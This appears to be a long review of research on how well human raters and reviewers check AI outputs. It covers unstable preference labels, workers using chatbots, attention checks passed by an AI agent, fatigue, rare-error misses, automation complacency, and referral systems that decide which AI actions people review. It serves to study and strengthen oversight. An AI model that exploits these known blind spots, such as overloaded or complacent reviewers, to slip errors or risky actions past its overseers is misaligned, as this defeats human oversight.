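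The sceptics' advantage in accuracy depends partly on how often the suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 20%. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 79% of the time. In both cases, the sceptic catches more errors but also needlessly changes more correct suggestions.

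### Labels without a preference behind them

A rater can follow the instructions without having a real opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave such different answers to the same political question over time that they seemed to have no stable view on it. He called their answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used to train AI systems may not record genuine preferences. The rater may have no real opinion (a "non-attitude"), may have constructed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out, or may have given an answer produced by the task itself, such as by misunderstanding it. Raters may also interpret a word like "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't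 reveal the difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs, or about 20%.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a person gave the same material scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the non-attitude cases, a person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. A person might see such an answer as balanced one day and evasive the next.

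The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% rate of non-attitudes among them can't be generalized to all labels. Classifying the cases also required guessing what the raters were thinking. PRISM participants typically scored several models' answers to the same message at once, so a greeting might have scored lower because it appeared next to a friendlier one.

Wording also affected people's ratings. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Across 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

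Ghafouri and colleagues think the strongest reply is that better statistical models could treat these problems as noise. This reply has considerable merit. Suppose 70% of raters with a real preference favour answer A, and a fifth of all labels are coin flips. A will still win 66% of the comparisons, so the coin flips reduce its lead without changing the winner. A shared shortcut is more dangerous because it can change the winner. If a quarter of raters always choose the longer answer and 60% of the rest choose the better one, a longer but worse answer wins 55% of the time.

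Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is partly systematic. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers don't claim to know whether the new verdicts would produce better models.

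The link between consistency and severity may come partly from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 has no room to differ by 15 points, whether or not she reads carefully. Consistency is also a poor test of effort, because a strong satisficer who gives everything a 50 is perfectly consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore keep the laziest raters and remove some careful ones who changed their minds.

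A simpler objection is that raters who contradict themselves weren't paying attention. One person in PRISM gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the 47 came from careless reading. But they reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. The strength of this reply depends on how well attention checks detect careless rating.

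### Raters who ask a language model

Some raters have an AI do the work for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of their summaries that 33% to 46% had used a language model.

Later estimates are similar. In a follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues, about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

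All three figures come from writing tasks, so they may not apply to rating. Choosing between two short answers takes one click, and pasting them into a chatbot would be more work than reading them. Raters are more tempted to use a chatbot when the answers are long and technical or when they have to write a justification. They are also harder to catch than writers, because a click has no writing style to analyse.

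AI-generated scores can look plausible. When Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same written answers as their human raters, its scores differed from the human averages by about 14 points out of 100. GPT-4o also scored answers about 10 points higher than the people who had originally held the conversations, while the new human raters gave almost the same scores as those people. But individual raters differ so much that a developer would struggle to pick out one AI-generated score among several human ones.

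Raters who use the same model to label answers may agree closely because they share a shortcut, as they would if they all picked the longer answer.

### Why attention checks detect less

An attention check is an item whose correct response should be obvious to anyone who reads it. In a common version, which Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, a long instruction tells the respondent to ignore the question below it and do something else. Another is the nonsensical answer that Broukhim and colleagues placed at the start of each session.

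Attention checks become easier to recognise with practice. The people in Beck and colleagues' survey had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, so many had probably seen such checks before. An experienced worker can learn to look for the odd instruction and skim everything else.

Language models weaken attention checks further because they are very good at reading instructions and rejecting nonsense. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to fill in online surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A rater who pastes everything into a chatbot may now be more likely to pass than a tired rater who is trying to answer honestly.

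Attention checks can miss careless raters who use a chatbot to pass them. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 of every 100 raters are careless, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of the careful ones. About 5% of the raters who pass are careless. Now suppose half of the careless raters use a chatbot that always passes. The check catches only 8 of the 20, and about 13% of those who pass are careless. The overall failure rate falls from about 18% to 10%, so the pool appears to have become more attentive, although the number of careless raters hasn't changed.

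A harder check, such as a plausible answer with one false date, would catch more people who skim. But it would also fail careful raters who don't know the date and have no time to look it up, and raters who use a chatbot might still pass.

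## How accuracy changes over a long session

A rater who passes an attention check at the start of a session may be tired or bored two hours later, or she may have become better at the task. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people notice fewer signals the longer they keep watch. It is much less certain that this happens to professionals who work at their own pace, as most people who check AI outputs do.

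### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to British radar operators in the Second World War. Operators searching for submarines detected fewer after about 30 minutes on watch, and those searching for aircraft detected fewer after about 45. In a laboratory study published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

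In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Accuracy fell most when events came quickly and when people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Researchers still disagree about whether accuracy falls because the task wears people out or because it gives them too little to do.

People can catch fewer errors late in a session because they have become more reluctant to flag anything, even if they can still tell errors from sound outputs just as well. Suppose a reviewer starts by catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 20% of sound outputs, and two hours later she catches 70% and wrongly flags 12%. Her d′, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is about 1.7 both times.

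Mackworth's signals also disappeared at once, so anyone whose attention lapsed at that moment missed them. An AI answer stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, but someone watching an agent's actions scroll past live is more like a radar operator.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four from real working conditions. The first was the wartime radar report. The second, a later study of 16 radar operators, found no decrement. In the third, airport security screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated weapons as those who stopped after 20 minutes, although performance fell over time when bags came quickly. The fourth, from Norwegian breast screening, found a small decline.

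### Telling fatigue from other causes

Accuracy can change over a session for at least five reasons, which call for different tests.

| Cause | What changes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Concentrating takes more and more effort | Accuracy recovers after a rest |
| Boredom | Attention drifts because the work is monotonous | Accuracy recovers after a spell of different work, without a rest |
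| Habituation | A familiar prompt or warning gets less of a reaction | A new design restores the reaction, without a rest or other work |
| Learning | Practice makes the rater faster or more accurate | The improvement remains after a rest |
| Departure of weaker workers | The people who stay are better than the original group | The improvement disappears when researchers follow the same people throughout |

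The last cause can hide a decline completely. Suppose 50 raters catch 80% of errors and another 50 catch 60%, for an average of 70%. An hour later, everyone's detection rate has fallen by five points and 40 of the weaker raters have left. The remaining 60 catch an average of 71.7%, so the group seems to have improved even though every rater got worse.

A good experiment would pay a fixed group to finish the session and give each person the items in a different random order. Without the random order, a run of hard items near the end would look like fatigue. The researchers would plant errors among sound outputs throughout the session. Halfway through, they would randomly assign people to carry on, rest or do a different task for the same length of time. If only the rested group recovered, fatigue would be the most likely cause. If the group that switched tasks recovered too, boredom would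 be a better explanation, though different work can also be restful.

Session start times should vary too, because the hundredth item usually comes later in the day than the first. In *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) found that time of day may affect how well radiologists recognise normal images, with poorer results in the late morning and late afternoon.

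### What happens in labelling sessions

Some well-known order effects in labelling don't depend on the length of the session. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or both. They labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly changed (35.4% and 33.8%). A seven-point gap is large enough to hide a modest effect of fatigue, so measuring fatigue requires keeping the questions the same throughout a session.

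The order of the items may also affect labels, even when raters aren't tired. For example, a rude tweet may seem mild after ten worse ones. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why people label offensive language differently, cites research from 2024 on item order but doesn't include order in its own models. Some of the variation that such models attribute to people or tweets could therefore come from order.

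Some crowd workers become less accurate during long sessions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Nine annotators' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, even though all nine had passed the attention checks.

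These nine annotators don't show that annotators in general get worse. The dataset has more than 2,500 annotators, who each labelled about 200 images, and some will have done worse in the second half by chance. Of 1,000 people with a constant accuracy of 90%, about seven would show a drop this large.

Broukhim and colleagues found that average scores stayed steady over 20 comparisons, but this is only weak evidence that people who compare AI answers keep rating equally well. A rater who scores some answers too high and others too low can keep the same average while becoming less accurate. Twenty comparisons is also a short session for someone who does this work all day.

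### Where the fall from 78% to 66% comes from

Breast screening is one of the few fields with detailed figures on how accuracy changes over a session, but the results conflict. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of tired experts and tests it on a curve in which radiologists' "recall" falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The paper attributes the curve to *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997).

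The word "recall" has two meanings here. In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of all screened women whom readers call back for further tests, most of whom turn out to be healthy. Cowley and Gale used data from PERFORMS, a British scheme in which readers assess themselves on a set of difficult cases. Scott and Gale, in *How much is enough?*, explain that "correct recall" in this scheme measures sensitivity, the share of cases needing further tests that the reader picks out. Zhang and colleagues also label their curve "correct recall", so the curve shows a fall in detection.

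Cowley and Gale report in their abstract that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes, but they give no percentages there. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, add that the test contained 120 cases, about a third of them malignant, and describe the result as a trend towards more misses and fewer false alarms. An earlier paper, *The time course of cancer detection performance*, says the pattern fits a rising threshold for calling women back.

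The fall in false alarms matters because Zhang and colleagues treat the curve as a loss of overall accuracy. If a third of cases are malignant, a 12-point fall in detection lowers overall accuracy by four points. A six-point rise in the share of healthy cases that readers clear would offset that loss.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also re-analysed six other studies in which readers worked through test sets, combining two of them because their methods were similar.

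| Images in one session | Change in share of abnormal cases detected | Change in share of normal cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (could be chance) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point (could be chance) | +27 points |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | Increased |
| About 50 women's mammograms | −7 points (could be chance) | +7 points (could be chance) |
| 27 women's mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |

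Detection fell most in the CT study, where the images scrolled past at a fixed speed. This is as expected from the laboratory research, since the readers couldn't slow down when they needed to. But most of the studies used only a few case orders, so some of the changes may come from harder or easier cases late in the session. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

### The randomised trial in breast screening

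In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through the batch in the same order. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study conducted in ordinary screening, tested whether reversing the order for one reader would find more cancers. Reversal could help if vigilance falls during a batch, because each reader starts with the women the other sees last.

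The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. According to the trial protocol (2014), both readers in some control group pairs read backwards, so that readers couldn't tell from the direction which group a batch was in.

| Outcome | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women called back for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
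| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but a moderate decline in the readers' accuracy would hardly have shown up in this comparison. Suppose each reader catches 78% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 66% in the second, and the two readers' misses are independent. If both read the batch in the same order, at least one of them catches 95.2% of the cancers in the first half and 88.4% in the second, an average of 91.8%. If they read it in opposite orders, at least one of them catches 92.5% in each half. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, using opposite orders would find one extra cancer for every 14,000 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had planned the trial to detect one extra cancer for every 2,000.

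The trial's time records give a better test. For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many women's mammograms each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They found no significant change in cancer detection over 200 women. Their estimate is compatible with a relative fall of up to about 11% over 100 women, such as from 78% to 69%, but a fall from 78% to 66% is just outside that range.

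The share of women the readers called back fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the hundredth woman and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Since the readers found about as many cancers while calling back fewer healthy women, their overall accuracy improved.

Half the batches in the intervention group were read in reverse order, and the call-back rate fell in both orders, so the fall can't be due to which women came at the end of a batch. The rate also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so the averages are unlikely to have changed just because readers who call back more women tended to stop earlier.

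The readers still chose when to take a break, so someone who felt tired could stop before her detection got worse. The results therefore don't show how well a reviewer who had to keep going would perform. The readers were also specialists who each examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and regularly had their results audited. A new rater paid per comparison has neither that experience nor that feedback.

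The Norwegian study covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 readings in a session, cancers detected fell by about 5% and false alarms by about 19%. The English data are consistent with a 5% fall, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to call women back. If English readers start by calling back women with very faint signs, a higher threshold would mostly reduce callbacks of healthy women. The researchers caution that the two countries' populations and screening intervals also differ.

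### Sending cases to someone who gets tired

In a system that learns to defer, an AI classifier handles some cases and sends the others to a person. The basic rule is to send a case when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. Standard versions assume that the person's accuracy stays the same all day.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, instead counts how many cases the person has already handled in the session, written ρ. The person's accuracy w first rises as she warms up:

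w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / a)², up to ρ = a

It then falls towards a minimum:

w(ρ) = w_min + (w_peak − w_min) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − b)]), after ρ = a

Here a is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, b is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. In a 100-case session with one of the researchers' example settings, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases, and falls to 83% after 40 and 73% after 60. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right about a case, that case would go to the person under the basic rule after 40 cases but not after 60.

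FALCON also accounts for the fact that every referral makes the person less reliable later. Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of being right and a fresh expert has a 90% chance. Sending the case to the expert raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, but it may be better to save the expert's attention for a case where the AI has only a 40% chance. FALCON learns this trade-off by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty for sending too many or too few cases overall.

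On four sets of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different shares of cases sent to the experts, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best alternative's. On one of these sets, its lead was 0.8 points when the experts stayed accurate and 5.0 points when they tired quickly, with every method trained on the matching fatigue pattern. But all the experts were simulated, including those in the test with the curve from 78% to 66%. Their errors depended only on workload, not on how hard a case was. In the model, every case is also equally tiring, and nobody recovers during a session.

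Mou and colleagues' system learns from a person's past accuracy at each point in a session, rather than assuming a fatigue curve in advance. It can also use feedback on her recent answers. When they replayed the real answers of three CIFAR-10H annotators, the system raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points over one that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same annotators, most of the gain came from accounting for the usual pattern of accuracy over a session, and removing the feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But once a system stops sending cases to someone, it gets no new answers from her and can't detect when she has recovered.

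### When fewer referrals catch more errors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software that decides which AI actions a person should review. If the software refers too few, it lets dangerous actions through without review. If it refers too many, the overloaded reviewer approves them without proper scrutiny. The safest number is somewhere in between. This conclusion follows from the paper's assumption that reviewers get steadily worse as their workload grows, and the paper doesn't test it on people.

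The curve from breast screening can illustrate the argument. If detection starts at 78% and falls in a straight line to 66% at the hundredth item, the average over N items is

average detection rate = 0.78 − 0.0006N

Checking more outputs can reduce the share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs, software ranks them by risk, and the riskiest 100 contain 80% of the errors. A reviewer who checks only those 100 has an average detection rate of 72%, so she catches 0.80 × 0.72 = 58% of all errors. If she checks all 400 in random order, her average detection rate falls to 54%, so she catches 54% of all errors.

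This result is fragile because the formula extends a trend over 100 readings to 400. It puts her detection rate at only 30% by the last output. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Errors caught with the riskiest 100 | Errors caught with all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection keeps falling, random order | 58% | 54% |
| Detection keeps falling, riskiest outputs first | 58% | 67% |
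| Detection levels off at 66% after 100 items, random order | 58% | 68% |
| Detection stays at 78% | 62% | 78% |

In the second row, the reviewer checks the riskiest 100 while she is fresh and then catches some of the errors in the other 300. The extra referrals therefore do harm only if she sees them before or among the risky ones, as she might when an agent's requests arrive one by one. Sending fewer also helps only if the risk ranking is good. If the riskiest 100 contained less than 75% of the errors, she would catch more by checking all 400, even in random order.

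## Why rare errors are missed

Checking the riskiest outputs also means that a reviewer comes across errors more often. If 400 outputs contain 20 errors and 16 of them are in the riskiest 100, a reviewer who checks only those 100 will find that 16% of the outputs contain an error, instead of 5%. This matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If it applies to AI outputs, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves.

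### Searching for something that is seldom there

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested the effect with pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage. Each picture showed overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, and participants had to say whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

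*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that images in screening work stay in view until the reader moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments are brief.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reports a similar experiment in which people looked for a tool among up to 18 objects. The table shows the results for ten participants who couldn't change their answers. The values of d′ (how well they told tools from other objects) and c (how much evidence they needed to report a tool) were calculated from the average rates.

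| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

By this calculation, the participants' ability stayed the same but their threshold changed. The estimates are rough because all ten participants together raised only about six false alarms in the 2% condition. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz found the same pattern across studies.

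### Quitting early or demanding more evidence

Someone who rarely finds a target may stop searching sooner and leave part of the picture unexamined, which lowers the inspection rate. She may also look straight at a target and dismiss it because she now needs stronger evidence before reporting one, which lowers the detection rate.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated these causes by gradually changing the share of pictures with a target, which fell from 100% to zero and rose again over 1,000 searches. As targets became rarer, participants answered "no" faster and needed more evidence to answer "yes". Their d′ and the time they took to report a target didn't change. A stricter threshold explains the extra misses but not the faster "no" answers, so Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people also quit searching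 earlier.

The participants' behaviour lagged behind the changes in prevalence. If reviewers adapt the same way, they will keep checking lightly for a while after an update makes an AI system less reliable.

Eye-tracking studies also support both causes. People often don't look at a rare target at all, and when they do, they are more likely to reject it than they would be if it were common.

Other experiments mix common and rare targets in the same search. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people still miss more of the rarer kind, even though early quitting and poor attention should affect both. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people missed 5% of the common targets and 37.5% of the rare ones. The common targets were specific objects, while the rare ones could be anything from a given category, which made them harder to find. The gap shrank when both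 kinds were equally common, and it disappeared when the category targets were four times as common as the specific ones. A reviewer with a list of typical AI mistakes may likewise miss a fault that is both unusual and not on her list.

### Hasty answers and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often notice the rare target only after pressing "no" out of habit. They let another ten participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. These corrections reduced the share of tools missed from 8% to 4%, 19% to 10% and 27% to 10% at the three prevalence levels, from highest to lowest. At the lowest level, participants had therefore noticed 17 of every 27 missed tools just after answering.

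Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong for a study of ten people. The miss rate still more than doubled from the highest prevalence to the lowest, although the difference could be due to chance. In 2009 Michael Van Wert and colleagues found that people searching more realistic luggage images still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

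Hasty key presses probably matter more in fast work. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment averaged less than three seconds per picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A habitual "no" could plausibly explain mistakes by someone clicking through short AI answers, but it is a less plausible explanation for mistakes by someone who spends ten minutes on a report.

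Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants looked for a T among L shapes 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After one in four searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to their predictions of who would miss one.

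The data don't fully support the paper's title. Participants couldn't know in advance whether a display contained a T, so if rarity made their minds wander, it should have done so equally often with and without one. But rarity clearly increased reports of mind wandering only when a T was present. Some people may have sensed that they had missed something and concluded that they hadn't been concentrating. Mind wandering also can't explain early quitting, because it made "no" answers slower, whereas rarity made them faster. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

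### Professionals and feedback

Training doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a test where half the cases had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security officers, and for drivers when road hazards become rare.

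In a large 2003 radiology study, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. This seems to conflict with the idea that people miss more cases when cases are rare. However, the study's measure of accuracy was designed to be independent of the radiologists' threshold for reporting an abnormality, much like d′. If rarity mainly makes people stricter about what they report, such a measure would hardly change even as they missed more cases.

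Feedback may determine whether people become more or less willing to report something as it becomes rarer. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked people to classify dots as blue or not. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more purplish dots blue, which is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues review evidence that feedback explains the difference. People who are repeatedly told they were right to say "nothing there" become reluctant to report anything, while those who get no feedback may start to doubt their idea of what counts. In an experiment on identifying abnormal blood cells, rarity made both novices and experts less willing to call a cell abnormal, but only when they received feedback.

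Reviewers of AI outputs often don't find out whether they missed something. This lack of feedback might keep them from becoming too strict about what counts as an error, but it probably doesn't protect them completely. Neither Fleck and Mitroff nor Dewis and colleagues gave participants feedback, although Fleck and Mitroff did tell them how common the targets were. Both studies still found that people missed targets more often when they were rare.

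### After the first fault

A reviewer who finds one error may still miss the next. Radiologists noticed decades ago that finding one abnormality could make them more likely to overlook another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the first discovery satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. Psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

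Researchers measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is the only one with how often they find it after finding another. If reviewers catch a wrong date 80% of the time when it is the only error, but 65% of the time after catching a misspelt name, the effect is 15 percentage points.

There are three main explanations:

- Satisfaction: people stop looking too soon after the first discovery. This probably accounts for only some of the misses, because eye tracking shows that people usually continue searching.
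- Perceptual set: people start looking for more of what they just found. A reviewer who has found one spelling mistake might look for others and overlook a false claim. If this is right, people should miss more when the second fault differs from the first.
- Resource depletion: remembering the first target uses up some of the attention or memory needed to find the second.

Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff tested the third explanation in 2013. People found more second targets when the program removed the first target from the display or highlighted it in colour. Replacing it with an ordinary object didn't help. Cain and Mitroff concluded that the main problem was having to remember the first target, which highlighting or removal made easier. By the same reasoning, a reviewer might miss fewer errors if she marks each one as soon as she finds it.

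The effect doesn't appear in every search. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which finding one target didn't make people less accurate at finding the next, even though one experiment used the standard design for studying the effect.

Differences between people can also hide the effect. In the code review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, developers who found one bug were no less likely to find the other, but they may have been better reviewers overall.

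Differences in skill between reviewers can hide subsequent search misses, in which finding one error makes a reviewer less likely to find another. If half of a group of reviewers catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 40%, two-thirds of those who find a given error will be from the better half. Without subsequent search misses, reviewers who found the first error would catch the second 67% of the time, and those who missed the first would catch it 50% of the time. If finding the first error lowered the chance of catching the second by 15 points, the rates would be 52% and 50%, and the effect would be hard to see. A proper test needs to compare how often similar reviewers catch the second error when the first is present and when it is absent.

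### When people rely on a reliable machine

A reliable AI system makes few errors, but its reliability also gives people a reason to depend on it. Aviation researchers studied this problem in the 1990s, when automatic systems had taken over much of the work in the cockpit. Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. Automation bias, a term from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, means using an automatic system's output instead of searching for information oneself.

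In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers also had to step in when the monitoring system failed. After about 20 minutes, they caught far fewer failures if the system's reliability stayed constant than if it kept rising and falling. When watching the engines was their only task, they detected failures well in both cases. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, and many people who use AI at work are in that position.

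In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students flew simulated missions with instruments that were always correct, and some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it. People can similarly miss a bug when software reports none, or accept a chatbot's wrong answer.

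Few experiments vary the quality of an AI and measure how carefully people check its output. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality while they assessed job applications. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and followed its recommendations more automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate overall, so the better advice did not make up for the reduced checking.

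In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. These findings are compatible because people can do less research and still prefer their own first impressions.

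Checking an AI's confident predictions less carefully can be reasonable. If the AI is right 99% of the time when it is confident and 70% of the time when it isn't, a check is 30 times as likely to find an error in an unconfident prediction. The habit becomes a problem when confident predictions are wrong more often than people expect.

### When a lower catch rate still means fewer errors

A falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get past the reviewer. The share of outputs that reach users with an error is

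error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. Over 10,000 pictures, people would miss 350 targets in the first case and 30 in the second. The total is lower in the second case because there are 50 times fewer targets, while the miss rate is only about four times higher.

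The total can still rise if the AI improves only slightly, as in this invented example:

| AI system | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Slightly better | 8% | 70% | 800 | 240 |
| Much better | 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Better still, with no checking | 1% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the AI makes 20% fewer errors, but reviewers miss 30% of them instead of 20%, so more errors reach users. The original system lets through errors in 2% of outputs even with checking, so any AI with an error rate below 2% would let through fewer errors even if nobody checked it.

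Counting errors this way has limits. A better AI may produce more outputs, and if the "much better" system produced 50,000 instead of 10,000, 500 errors would reach users. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Errors also vary in severity, so one wrong drug dose can do more harm than a hundred misspelt names.

An average catch rate can also hide a very low rate for the rarest kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. But if reviewers behave similarly, they could catch most of an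 AI's errors and still miss most instances of a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

### Whether an AI label makes people check less

If people rely too much on AI, they might check something less carefully when told that an AI produced it. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, people are less likely to correct mistakes they attribute to AI, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

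Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of five answers right, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

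| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

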